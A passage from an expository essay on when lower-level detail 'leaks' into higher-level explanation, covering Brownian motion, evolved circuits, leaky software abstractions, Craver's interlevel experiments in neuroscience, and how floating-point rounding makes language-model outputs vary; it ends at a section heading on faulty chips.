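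Perrin also estimated N by counting grains at different heights to see how quickly they thin out, as air does up a mountain. *Mouvement brownien et grandeurs moléculaires* (Perrin, 1909) gave 7.05 × 10²³ from this method and 7.15 × 10²³ from displacements. Both figures are more than 15 per cent too high. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because the methods shared some of the same grains and therefore any error in measuring the grains' radius. Better support came from unrelated phenomena. The blueness of the sky gave 6.5 × 10²³, the electric charge on microscopic dust gave 6.1 × 10²³, and radioactivity gave between 6.2 × 10²³ and 7.0 × 10²³.

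Physicists used Brownian motion to work out how many molecules there are in a given amount of a substance, but they could not use it to locate any particular molecule. Each displacement of a suspended particle results from an enormous number of molecular collisions, which hides nearly everything about the individual ones.

### What makes a leak large or small

Einstein's formula shows why nobody noticed this effect in larger objects. The mean square displacement is inversely proportional to the radius. If a marble with a radius of one centimetre could stay suspended in water, it would move about 0.036 micrometres in 30 seconds, less than a tenth of the wavelength of visible light. Rotation decreases even faster with size. Perrin notes that a sphere with ten times the diameter has a tenth of the mean square displacement but a thousandth of the mean square rotation.

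Physicists use a similar idea in effective theories, which describe low-energy processes without describing what happens over much shorter distances. The short-distance detail can still change the values of constants such as a particle's mass or charge, but experimenters can measure these without knowing what determines them. Its other effects are proportional to a power of E/M, where E is the energy of the process and M is the much higher energy at which the hidden detail would become visible.

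In the 1930s Enrico Fermi described beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton and emits an electron and a neutrino, as if it all happened at a single point. The interaction involves a heavy particle, the W boson, and extends over a very short distance. The same interaction causes the decay of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. The muon's mass is equivalent to about 106 million electronvolts and the W boson's to about 80,000 million, so the square of their ratio, (E/M)², is less than two millionths. Ignoring the short distance changes the muon's predicted decay rate by about one part in a million.

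Decays that turn a neutron into a proton are slow because the W boson is so heavy, yet they are easy to detect. Neither electromagnetism nor the force that holds nuclei together can cause this change, so no larger effect hides the decays. Physicists used the rate of such decays and some other measurements to predict the W boson's approximate mass before experimenters at CERN found the particle in 1983.

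Having many parts shields a higher level from small differences between them mainly when those differences are independent and average out. They don't average out when a system copies the same difference many times. In sickle-cell disease, a change to a single letter of DNA replaces one amino acid in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Each red blood cell contains roughly 270 million haemoglobin molecules, and a fault in just one would have no noticeable effect. But in someone who inherits the change from both parents, most of the molecules have the same fault. After giving up their oxygen, the faulty molecules tend to stick together in long fibres, which bend the cells into a sickle shape, and the stiffened cells can block small blood vessels.

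Researchers traced this effect down from the patient to the molecule. The Chicago doctor James Herrick described the oddly shaped cells in 1910. In 1949 Linus Pauling and colleagues showed that the patients' haemoglobin carried a different electric charge, and in the 1950s Vernon Ingram identified the altered amino acid.

A search process can also make leaks matter, because it may come to rely on any physical effect that improves a design's score. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how artificial evolution produced a circuit that could distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. A computer loaded each design in a population onto a real chip with reconfigurable cells, measured the output and scored it. It then combined the better designs, added random changes and repeated the process. According to Tommy McDaniel's slides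 on the paper, each design was a string of 1,800 bits that configured a 10-by-10 block of cells.

Engineers normally use a clock in such circuits, so that each part reads the voltages only after they have settled at 0 or 1. The exact voltages then matter very little. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) points out that Thompson's circuit had no clock, yet after thousands of generations it could tell the tones apart. The chip's cells were designed as logic gates, but the evolved circuit did not use them for logic.

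Thompson tested which cells mattered by fixing them at constant values. Many made no difference, but fixing some cells with no wired path to the working part of the circuit made the circuit perform worse. These cells presumably affected it by a route missing from the wiring diagram, such as the shared power supply or electromagnetic effects between neighbouring cells. An engineer would avoid depending on such effects, since they are hard to predict and may differ on another chip. The search scored only the output on this chip, so it had no reason to rule them out.

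### Diagnosing machines and minds

Programmers also have to deal with leaks on hardware that people designed rather than evolved. In software, an abstraction is a simplified way of using something that hides how it works. In a 2002 essay, the programmer Joel Spolsky proposed a "law of leaky abstractions": "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." One of his examples is TCP, a set of rules for sending data over a network that sometimes loses it. TCP resends whatever goes missing, so a program can treat the connection as reliable. But resending doesn't help if someone cuts the cable, and if the network is overloaded, everything arrives slowly.

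Another of Spolsky's examples is a database. Two logically equivalent requests return the same records, but one may take thousands of times as long because the database searches for them differently. Whether this level leaks therefore depends on which behaviour we want to predict, since the meaning of a request determines which records it returns but not how long it takes. Spolsky's law is more plausible if behaviour includes speed and breakdowns than if it includes only correct answers.

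Spolsky concluded that abstractions save people time working but not time learning, because they still need to understand the hidden workings when something goes wrong. The Architect Elevator, a blog about software architecture, illustrates the danger of not understanding them with Air Transat Flight 236 from Toronto to Lisbon. The pilots noticed that the oil in one engine was unusually cold and its pressure unusually high. Half an hour later, they received a warning that the fuel was unbalanced, so they pumped fuel from one tank to another. Both problems came from a fuel leak near the engine. Fuel cools the oil in this type of engine, so the extra flow had made the oil too cold. The fuel they transferred was leaking out too, and the plane ran out of fuel 65 miles from the nearest air base. The pilots glided to the Azores and landed without major injuries.

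The cold oil and the fuel imbalance appeared on the dials as separate problems. Someone who knew how the fuel cooled the oil could have recognised a common cause. The Architect Elevator describes a similar case from Google's early years, when its search index was giving wrong results. Engineers had debugged it intensively without success, assuming that the operating system and programming language were working properly. Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat then looked at the raw binary data and found that some memory chips held corrupted values.

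A leak can reveal hidden detail even when every answer is correct. For example, a program might check a password one letter at a time and stop at the first mistake. It reports only "right" or "wrong", but it takes slightly longer if the first letter is correct. An attacker who can time it accurately can find the first letter, then the second, and so on. For a password of eight lower-case letters, she needs at most 208 different guesses instead of about 209 billion, though she may have to repeat each one many times to measure the delay. A programmer can remove this leak by making the program check every letter before it answers.

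Psychologists also use timing to investigate processes they can't see, but a person's response time can depend on what she believes as well as on how her mind works. In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a way to separate these influences. He called a process cognitively penetrable if changing a person's beliefs or goals changes it in a way that makes sense given their content. He argued that the mind's fixed architecture, the basic machinery that thinking uses, can't be penetrable.

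Visual illusions are a simple example. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards at its ends and the other has them pointing inwards. Measuring the lines convinces people they are equal, but the lines still look unequal. This suggests the process responsible is impenetrable, at least to that belief. Alcohol can affect how people see, but that doesn't make vision penetrable, because alcohol does not work by giving people reasons to see differently.

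Pylyshyn applied the test to mental images. In a 1978 experiment, Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues asked people to memorise a map of an imaginary island and then picture moving from one landmark to another. The further apart the landmarks were, the longer people took. Kosslyn inferred that mental images have a spatial layout, so that crossing more of the image takes more time. Pylyshyn replied that people know longer journeys take longer, and might reproduce that difference when asked to imagine one. When he and a colleague asked people to imagine a light going off in one place and coming on in another, the distance between the two places no longer affected how long they took.

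The effect of distance therefore depends on what people take the task to be. This makes the original timings poor evidence about fixed architecture. But the second result doesn't show that images have no spatial layout. Kosslyn's supporters can answer that people who imagine a light switching on don't scan the image at all, so distance shouldn't affect their timings.

An impenetrable process also isn't necessarily innate. People are slower to name the colour of a word's ink if the word names a different colour, even if they know they should ignore the word. Reading is learned, so practice can apparently make a process hard for a person's beliefs and goals to change.

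### How much does living cognition leak?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to try to separate cognition from the body. In *Clark's Law*, a short essay for Edge, the philosopher Andy Clark states his law as "Everything leaks." Psychology leaks into biology, biology into physics, and the mind into the body and the world. He calls levels a "useful fiction" that suits textbooks but seldom advances scientific understanding.

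Stapleton (2016), in *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment*, makes a more detailed case that some physiological details usually regarded as background belong in any account of how cognition works. Describing the algorithm, in Marr's sense, would then involve describing much of what he would have called the implementation. One of her reasons is that signals from inside the body seem to influence perception and give people a basic sense of what is good or bad for them. She also relies on Thompson's circuit and on a type of artificial neural network called a GasNet.

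Brain cells signal with gases such as nitric oxide as well as through their connections. In 2002 Tom Smith and colleagues evolved controllers for robots that had to find a white triangle in a black-walled arena while avoiding a white square. Some controllers were ordinary networks, and in others, called GasNets, the units also responded to the local concentration of a simulated gas. Both types learned the task and evolved equivalent timing mechanisms, but the GasNets consistently needed fewer generations. Stapleton concludes that a description covering only what the finished controllers have in common would leave out what made the GasNets so easy to adapt.

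This is reasonable if we want to explain how easily the controllers adapt, but we may not need the gas to explain how a finished controller steers. The gas was also simulated by a computer program, which reproduced its useful effects without any nitric oxide, so those effects depended on how the signal spread and faded. Stapleton accepts that other materials could in principle carry out the same functions, but she claims that we would have to describe those functions in much finer detail than most cognitive scientists expect. Her view therefore still allows a level of explanation above the chemistry.

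Thompson's circuit is a better example of dependence on physical detail, but it evolved under less varied conditions than animals do. The computer tested every design on the same part of one chip. Natural selection tests genes in many bodies, at different temperatures and with different accidents of growth, so it is less able to rely on the peculiarities of one body. In 2000 Thompson and Paul Layzell reported evolving a circuit by testing designs on several chips under different conditions, and the result was much more robust. This argument applies only to effects that vary between bodies. If nitric oxide spreads in much the same way in every brain, evolution can use that effect.

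Clark is probably right that nearly every level leaks if even the smallest effect counts. Whether a leak matters depends on how large it is, in bits or in micrometres, compared with the accuracy we need. The suspended marble leaks too, but we can predict where it will be in 30 seconds without knowing about the molecules. Simon points out that we usually want to predict only a few properties of a system, so we need to know only the internal structure that affects those properties. Scientists knew a great deal about the behaviour of matter before they knew about molecules, which would have been impossible if every leak had mattered.

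How much molecular randomness leaks into a nerve cell's behaviour can depend on the input the cell receives. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected currents into nerve cells in slices of rat cortex. When the current was constant, the timing of the cells' electrical pulses drifted apart from one trial to the next, presumably because of random molecular events inside the cells. When the current fluctuated, more like the input a cell receives in a living brain, the pulses recurred at the same times to within about a millisecond. Predicting the pulses would therefore require much less molecular detail with a fluctuating current than with a constant one. However, the experiment measured single cells in brain slices, and small differences in timing might still add up across a large network.

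When a leak is large enough to matter, adding one variable may account for most of it. Lack of sleep affects reasoning through many chemical changes, but a psychologist who records how long people have slept can predict much of the effect without measuring those changes. For nitric oxide, researchers would need data from real brains. They could predict an animal's behaviour from the electrical activity of its nerve cells, then add the local concentration of the gas and see how much the predictions improve.

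## Intervening at one level and measuring at another

An experimenter can change one part of a system and measure what the whole system does, or set the whole system going and record what happens in one part. Both are interlevel experiments, and neuroscientists rely on them to find out which parts of a nervous system contribute to a behaviour.

### Three types of experiment

In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Carl Craver described three common types of experiment that intervene at one level and measure at another. In an interference experiment, the experimenter removes or blocks a part and checks whether the behaviour changes. In a stimulation experiment, she stimulates the part and checks whether the behaviour follows. In an activation experiment, she gets the organism to perform the behaviour and records the part's activity, as researchers do when they scan people's brains during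 a task. Craver also mentioned a rarer type, the deprivation experiment, in which the experimenter prevents the organism from doing something and looks for changes in its parts.

The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, backs away from a light touch near the head. Craver, Glennan and Povich use this reflex as their main example in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, and biologists have done all three types of experiment on it. In 1985 Martin Chalfie and colleagues used a laser to kill the touch-sensing cells at the front of the worm. The worms no longer backed away when touched lightly on the head, though they still responded to a light touch near the tail. In 2003 Hiroshi Suzuki and colleagues touched living worms and saw calcium rise in their touch-sensing cells, a sign that the cells were active. In 2005 Georg Nagel and colleagues put a light-sensitive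 channel into such cells, and blue light then made the worms withdraw without being touched.

These results show that the touch-sensing cells meet both conditions of Craver's mutual manipulability criterion. Killing or activating the cells changes whether the worm backs away, and making the worm back away by touching its head changes their activity. If neither intervention had an effect, Craver would count the cells as irrelevant to the behaviour.

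Either condition alone would count too many things as components. When someone works on a mental task, more blood flows to the active regions of the brain, so an activation experiment will detect the extra blood. But according to Craver, preventing the increase would not stop the person from doing the task, so the extra blood isn't a component. Stopping the heart would end any mental task, but completing a word from its first few letters barely changes what the heart does, so Craver treats the heart as a background condition.

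In both cases only one of the two conditions fails. Craver's rule for irrelevance requires both to fail, so it leaves these cases undecided, and Craver and colleagues accept this. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that Craver repeatedly ruled parts out in his book because one condition failed. They have a point, because Craver wanted to judge explanations by whether they include all and only the relevant components, and a criterion that can't exclude the blood flow is not much help with that.

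### How few neurons can change behaviour

Killing a few cells in a worm removes a noticeable fraction of its nervous system. A mouse has around 70 million neurons, so it is less obvious that changing a handful of them would affect its behaviour. Researchers had long known that passing current through an electrode in the brain can influence an animal's decisions, but the current excites an unknown number of cells.

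In 2008 Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht reported experiments in which they stimulated one neuron at a time in rats. They first trained the rats to lick for a reward when they detected a weak current in the barrel cortex, the area that processes touch from the whiskers. They then placed a fine glass pipette beside a single neuron and used it to make the neuron fire a short train of pulses. They also ran trials without stimulation to measure how often the rats licked anyway. On average, stimulating a neuron produced an extra response in about 5 per cent of trials. The effect was weak for cells that were probably excitatory, and stronger but more variable for cells that were probably inhibitory.

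An effect this small takes a lot of data to detect. Suppose a rat licks in 20 per cent of trials without stimulation and 25 per cent of trials with it. An experimenter would need about 1,100 trials of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. If half the trials include stimulation, knowing whether a trial is one of them reduces uncertainty about whether the rat will lick by only about 0.003 bits.

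Henry Dalgleish and colleagues (2020) asked how many neurons must be activated for a mouse to detect the stimulation. They made excitatory neurons in the barrel cortex sensitive to light, activated selected ones with a laser, and recorded the surrounding cells at the same time. The mice had learned to lick when they detected the stimulation. By varying the number of neurons they activated, the researchers estimated that detection began at about 14 neurons and stopped improving at about 37. The relation between the number of neurons and the mice's performance could shift with learning, so these numbers aren't fixed properties of the mouse brain.

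One neuron was enough for the rats and the mice needed 14, but these results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments tested for different things. Houweling and Brecht looked for any change in how often the rats licked, averaged over many trials and cells, while Dalgleish and colleagues looked for the point at which the mice could detect the stimulation. The animals and methods also differed, and the mouse experiment used only excitatory cells, the kind that had weak effects in rats.

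Dalgleish and colleagues also found that activating the chosen neurons suppressed their neighbours. This makes the mice's sensitivity more surprising, because the surrounding network was counteracting the extra activity.

Both experiments show that stimulating a very small number of cells can affect behaviour, but not that a rodent normally feels its whiskers through so few cells. The animals had practised reporting artificial stimulation, and moving a whisker would activate a different pattern of cells.

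### Whether a whole can change its own parts

Craver and Bechtel (2007) argue in *Top-down causation without top-down causes* that wholes never cause changes in their own parts. This makes activation experiments harder to interpret than they look. Touching a worm's head seems to change the activity of its cells by changing the behaviour of the whole worm. But the cells' activity is part of the worm's backing away, and a cause has to be distinct from its effect. Craver and Bechtel quote the philosopher David Lewis, who pointed out that saying a whole sentence doesn't cause the speaker to say the first half of it. Causes also normally come before their effects and don't depend on them, whereas a whole and its parts change together and depend on each other.

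One view is that apparent top-down causes combine two familiar relations: causation within a level, and the relation between a whole and its parts. For example, when someone starts running, her muscle cells use more sugar. Nerve signals make the muscle fibres contract, and the contractions, which are part of the running, use up sugar. This describes everything that happens without the running exerting any further influence on the cells. The argument applies only to things and their own parts, so a virus infecting an elephant isn't puzzling, because the virus isn't part of the elephant.

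The problem is more serious because Craver stated his criterion in terms of James Woodward's account of interventions. An ideal intervention on X to test its effect on Y must not affect Y except through X. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), Baumgartner and Gebharter argued that nobody can intervene on a whole in this way to test its effect on its parts. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Potassium ions leave certain cells, the pressure in the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. The folding can't change unless something in this process changes too, so anything that makes the leaf fold must also change some of the parts. It can't do so through the folding, because the folding doesn't cause changes in its own parts. Such an intervention is "fat-handed", meaning that it changes more than the variable it aims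 at.

Experimenters often face a more ordinary kind of fat-handedness. A drug meant to block one receptor may also block another, and a more selective drug would solve the problem. But no improvement in technique will let anyone fold a mimosa leaf without changing anything that makes up the folding.

Woodward had already revised his account in 2011 to deal with variables that can't vary independently. The revision is reasonable for many purposes. Heating a gas necessarily changes how its molecules move, and nobody thinks this makes a heater unsuitable for testing the effects of temperature. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that the revision still doesn't make Craver's criterion work. They propose a further change that does, but with that change mutual manipulability alone is no longer evidence that a part is a component, because an intervention that changed the part and the whole by separate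 routes would produce the same data.

They suggest using the fat-handedness as evidence, and Baumgartner and Casini developed this into a full criterion. Roughly, the components of a behaviour are a minimal set of parts such that nothing can change the behaviour without changing at least one of them. An investigator studying the mimosa would look for a way to make the leaf fold without changing the potassium, the pressure or the tissue. If many serious attempts failed, the best explanation would be that changes in these parts make up the folding. Baumgartner and Casini acknowledge that this conclusion is never certain, because the next attempt might succeed.

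### The 2021 revision

Craver and his co-authors responded to the objection differently. They no longer treat an activation experiment as an intervention on a whole. A behaviour such as backing away begins with an input, the touch, and ends with an output, the movement. The touch comes before the cells' activity and isn't made up of it, so an experimenter can intervene on the touch without conceptual difficulty. Each type of experiment then tests an ordinary causal claim.

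| Experiment | What the experimenter does | What she measures | What she learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interference | Touches the head while blocking the cell | The movement | Whether the touch needs the cell to produce the movement |
| Stimulation | Drives the cell directly | The movement | Whether the cell can produce the movement |
| Activation | Touches the head | The cell's activity and the movement | Whether the touch activates the cell when it produces the movement |

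A cell that passes all three tests lies causally between the touch and the movement, and Craver and colleagues now think that this is what makes it a component. They also require the activity that the experimenter blocks or produces to be of the same kind as the activity she records in the activation experiment, and within an overlapping range. For example, brushing a worm's head makes a touch-sensing cell fire faster, and making the cell fire extremely fast can kill it. This doesn't show that brushing kills the cell, because brushing never makes it fire that fast. We would need to check the experiments on rats and mice in a similar way before using them to draw conclusions about normal touch.

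Baumgartner and Casini reply that a part can pass every one of these tests without transmitting the effect. Their example is abstract, but we can imagine it as a worm with two sensory cells, A and B, where B always responds to touch:

- In a cold worm, A is active whether or not anything touches the worm, and the worm backs away only if both cells are active. Blocking A therefore stops the response to touch.
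- In a hungry worm, touch doesn't activate A, but driving A directly makes the worm back away.
- In a warm, well-fed worm, touch activates both cells, but only B makes the worm back away.

An experimenter would wrongly conclude that A is a component if she did the interference experiment on cold worms, the stimulation experiment on hungry ones and the activation experiment on warm, well-fed ones. There is no condition in which touch makes the worm back away by activating A. She can avoid this mistake by keeping the background conditions the same, holding B fixed, and checking whether touch still affects the movement.

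They also object that touching a worm doesn't change the relation between touch and movement. Changing that relation would require rewiring the worm's nervous system. If the behaviour to be explained is the relation, as the revision seems to imply, an activation experiment doesn't manipulate the behaviour. The revised criterion also can't show that something isn't a component, because it gives only a sufficient condition for being one.

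In *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, Şerban (2026) argues that the revision solves the problem of incoherent interventions by giving up what was distinctive about components. If a component is just something causally between an input and an output, the experiments provide evidence only of causal mediation. She uses experiments on the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell, to argue that researchers don't need a separate part-whole relation to interpret their results. On her view, mechanistic explanations succeed because researchers have good methods for investigating causes at several scales.

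The revision describes experimental practice better than the original criterion did, and most experimenters could adopt it without changing their methods. But Şerban seems right that, under the revision, constitution adds little to the interpretation of these experiments. The part-whole relation still matters for describing the result, since the touch-sensing cells are inside the worm and the hair or laser the experimenter uses is not. We usually learn this from anatomy, though, rather than from the experiment.

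### Downward causation

Defenders of downward causation often have different cases in mind from the ones Craver and Bechtel reject. Woodward's *Downward Causation Defended* (2021) requires only that an intervention on a higher-level variable would change a lower-level one. One of his examples is the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane, which affects whether individual channels in the membrane open. In work published in 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used an electronic circuit to hold this voltage at values they chose, and measured the resulting currents across the membrane.

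Craver and Bechtel could accept this example. A channel is part of the cell, but its opening is not part of the earlier voltage that caused it, so the cause and the effect are distinct. Without the circuit, ions flowing through the open channels change the voltage, which then affects the channels again. The influence goes both ways between the levels, but each step comes after the last, so nothing causes itself. Robertson and Wilson's example of a desire to type that makes someone's fingers move is similarly unproblematic because fingers aren't parts of a desire.

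The cosmologist George Ellis makes stronger claims in *Recognising Top-Down Causation* (2012). He says that X has a causal effect on Y if changing X reliably changes Y in a given context. By this standard, software affects electrons, because the same keystrokes send electrons along different paths in a word processor and in a photo editor. In another of his examples, the average density of the early universe determined how fast it expanded and therefore how fast it cooled. The cooling set the rates of nuclear reactions and so the amount of helium they produced.

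We can describe the computer without any top-down influence. On a given run, electric charges in the memory realise the program and affect where other charges go. Ellis objects that the pattern of the charges is what matters, since the same program can run on different hardware. The pattern does explain the output better than a list of charges would, and it would be wrong to dismiss it because of Kim's exclusion argument. But for the pattern to explain the output better, the program only has to be at a closed level. The pattern doesn't have to do anything to the electrons beyond what the charges realising it do.

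In *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts*, Ellis (2020) goes further, claiming that particle physics alone is not causally complete in a digital computer, because algorithms determine the outcomes. This is harder to accept, because a physical description that includes the charges storing the program already includes whatever makes this algorithm run and not another. A description without those charges is incomplete only because it covers too little of the physical system. Ellis is more persuasive when he says that higher-level conditions constrain lower-level events, as a chip's wiring restricts where its electrons can go. Engineers routinely use such constraints without doubting that the physics of electrons is complete.

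### How these experiments mislead

An experimenter can do everything the criteria require and still draw the wrong conclusion, most easily from an interference experiment. One common reason is that other parts compensate. Craver and colleagues point out that removing one of a person's kidneys normally leaves the concentration of the blood plasma unchanged, because the other kidney does the extra work. Someone who tested only one kidney at a time might conclude that neither was involved. She could discover the mistake by making heavier demands on the remaining kidney, or by briefly blocking both kidneys in an animal.

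Briefly blocking one part of a system gives the other parts less time to adjust, but it can also disturb them and so make the blocked part look more important than it is. In 2015 Timothy Otchy and colleagues reported that temporarily silencing the motor cortex of rats severely disrupted a learned movement, although rats recover the same skill after permanently losing that area. They found the same pattern in the songs of zebra finches and traced it to a second brain area, further along the pathway. Suddenly silencing the first area upset activity in the second, which could control the song without the first once its own activity had returned to normal.

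Interference can also damage something that several parts share, such as a blood vessel or a bundle of nerve fibres. Monkeys that had lost the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, were slow to change their choices when the reward moved from one object to another, and researchers inferred that the area was needed for this. But surgeons had removed it by suction, which can also cut fibres that connect other areas. In 2013 Peter Rudebeck and colleagues instead used a toxin that kills the cells but spares the passing fibres, and the monkeys changed their choices normally. The monkeys in the earlier studies were probably slow because the surgery had cut nearby fibres.

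Even if the damage is confined to the target, an interference experiment shows only that the part is necessary for the behaviour. A bicycle won't go anywhere without its bottom bracket, the fitting in which the pedal axle turns, but nobody can make the bicycle move by changing the bracket. Craver and colleagues still count the bracket as a component. Baumgartner and Casini reply that it is then hard to say why gravity and the friction of the road aren't components too. Whichever side is right, the bracket doesn't explain the bicycle's speed, which depends on the pedalling. It would likewise be a mistake to treat the transistors that Jonas and Kording found necessary for only one video game as an explanation of that game's behaviour.

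Stimulating a part of a system can help show whether it is responsible for a behaviour or merely makes it possible, especially if the experimenter predicts what form the behaviour will take. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome trained monkeys to report which way a field of dots was moving. While the monkeys watched, the experimenters stimulated small groups of neurons that respond most strongly to one direction of motion, and the monkeys then chose that direction more often. Those neurons also need oxygen, but giving a monkey more oxygen would not make it choose one direction more often.

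## When rounding and hardware faults change what a neural network does

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. The chips that run it don't appear in its equations, so the equations are a good candidate for a closed level. But the chips store numbers with limited precision and occasionally make arithmetic errors, and either could affect the network's behaviour.

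The network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by constants called weights, adds up the products, and applies a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation. With that function, a unit that receives 2 and 3 with weights of 1 and −0.5 has an activation of 0.5. If the second weight were −1, the sum would be −1 and the activation 0.

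To train a network, engineers run examples through it (the forward pass) and calculate the loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. A backward pass then calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The training program uses the gradient to adjust all the weights a little, then repeats the process many thousands of times.

A language model is a neural network that takes in a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It often picks at random according to the probabilities, but in greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token. Under greedy decoding, the network's equations determine a single reply to a given prompt, unless two tokens are exactly tied for most probable.

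### Why the order of addition matters

In exact arithmetic, numbers have the same total whatever order we add them in. On a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, an example from Thinking Machines Lab's September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers usually store such numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets their scale. The usual 64-bit format has about 16 significant digits. Near 10²⁰, its neighbouring numbers are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 changes nothing.

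Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000 each time and ends with 1000. If it adds the first pair and the second pair separately, it gets 1000 and 8, and rounds their sum from 1008 to 1010. The exact answer is 1012.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, so a change in the order of addition slightly changes its probabilities.

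### One prompt, eighty replies

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large language model, 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", while the other eight said "New York City".

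Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got exactly the same result every time. The forward pass of a language model also normally contains no operation whose result depends on which part of the chip finishes first. The lab found that differing outputs for the same prompt are therefore not caused by the GPU doing many calculations at once and adding the results in whatever order they finish, which is a common explanation.

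The replies differ because a server processes requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. In a large batch, each GPU core can calculate whole sums by itself. In a small one, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then add the partial results. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition, which affects the rounding.

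A small rounding difference changes the next token only if the two most probable tokens are almost tied, much as a small change in voltage matters only when a memory cell is close to the line between 0 and 1. Once a token changes, the model is continuing a different text, so the replies can become increasingly different.

Every run used the same weights and prompt, so the differences between the replies are a leak. The leak is about 0.07 bits at the 103rd token. For the complete replies, it is at least about 3.7 bits, because the most common reply made up 7.8 per cent of the total, and at most about 6.3 bits, because there were only 80 different replies. Queens is part of New York City, so the leak at the 103rd token barely affected what the reply claimed.

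As with the particle that strikes a memory cell, whether the variation looks random depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. The server gives the same replies if it receives exactly the same set of requests again, but a single user can't see the other requests, so the variation looks random to her.

Thinking Machines Lab removed this variation by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This meant rewriting matrix multiplication, attention (which combines information from different tokens) and a step that rescales activations. All 1,000 replies were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025)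 describes adding the method to SGLang, another program for running language models.

The fix resembles the refresh circuit in a computer's memory. The arithmetic is still inexact, but the batch size no longer affects the output. A different type of GPU or software version may still change the result.

Storing numbers with more digits also reduces the effect of rounding on a model's output. Language models often use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant decimal digits. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics competition, the accuracy of one model that writes out its reasoning had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points in bfloat16, or nearly three questions. In a 32-bit format, its accuracy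 barely varied. If two models differ by a few points on a test like this, rounding could be the cause.

The 32-bit format needs twice as much memory as a 16-bit format. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a less demanding method that makes outputs match more often across number formats. It adds less than 4 per cent to response times when the server handles at most four requests at once, but it doesn't guarantee identical outputs.

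### When two programs run the same weights

Rounding can do more damage in reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Engineers often use one program to generate answers quickly and another to calculate the gradients. Both programs use the same weights, but they do the arithmetic differently, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same answer. The simplest training methods assume these probabilities are equal.

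The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences can build up. If one program gave each of 1,000 tokens a probability 0.1 per cent lower than the other did, its probability for the whole answer would be about 63 per cent lower. (In practice, some of the differences cancel out.)

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) measured this mismatch by generating 32 answers to each question and recalculating their probabilities in the training program with the same weights. In bfloat16, the mismatch grew with the length of the answer. It was about 24 times smaller in FP16, another 16-bit format, which has three more bits for digits and three fewer for the exponent.

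Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems in three ways. When the engineers ignored the mismatch, the model's scores collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly when they weighted each answer by the ratio of its two probabilities, and also when they made the two programs agree to the last bit. There was only one run of each kind, so the experiment doesn't show how often ignoring the mismatch leads to a collapse. But it suggests that engineers can either correct for the mismatch at the higher level or prevent it.

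### A network that depends on rounding

Training can also make use of rounding. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a network without the usual nonlinear function in its units. In exact arithmetic, extra layers would not let such a network do anything more, because multiplying by one set of weights and then another is the same as multiplying once by a third set.

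The smallest normal positive number in the 32-bit format is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, which OpenAI calls *min*. Some of the software's operations rounded any number of smaller magnitude to zero, so the order of addition could change the result. Suppose we add 2.5 *min*, −1.6 *min* and 1 *min*, which should give 1.9 *min*. Adding the first two gives 0.9 *min*, which becomes zero, so the total is 1 *min*. Adding the last two first gives −0.6 *min*, which also becomes zero, so the total is 2.5 *min*.

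OpenAI scaled the network's activations down to this range and trained it to recognise handwritten digits. Standard training reached 92 per cent accuracy on new digits. It couldn't use this effect because it calculates gradients from equations that don't include the rounding. OpenAI also trained the network with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that improve the score. This method reached 96.7 per cent.

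Like Thompson's evolved circuit, this network relies on an effect that designers normally ignore. The experiment shows that training can exploit rounding. But because OpenAI deliberately moved the activations into a range that ordinary networks don't normally use, it is weak evidence that training often does so.

The equations alone can't explain why this network did so well, because they imply it is no better than a one-layer network. An explanation has to include the rule for very small numbers, but it doesn't have to mention voltages or transistors.

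### Chips that calculate wrongly

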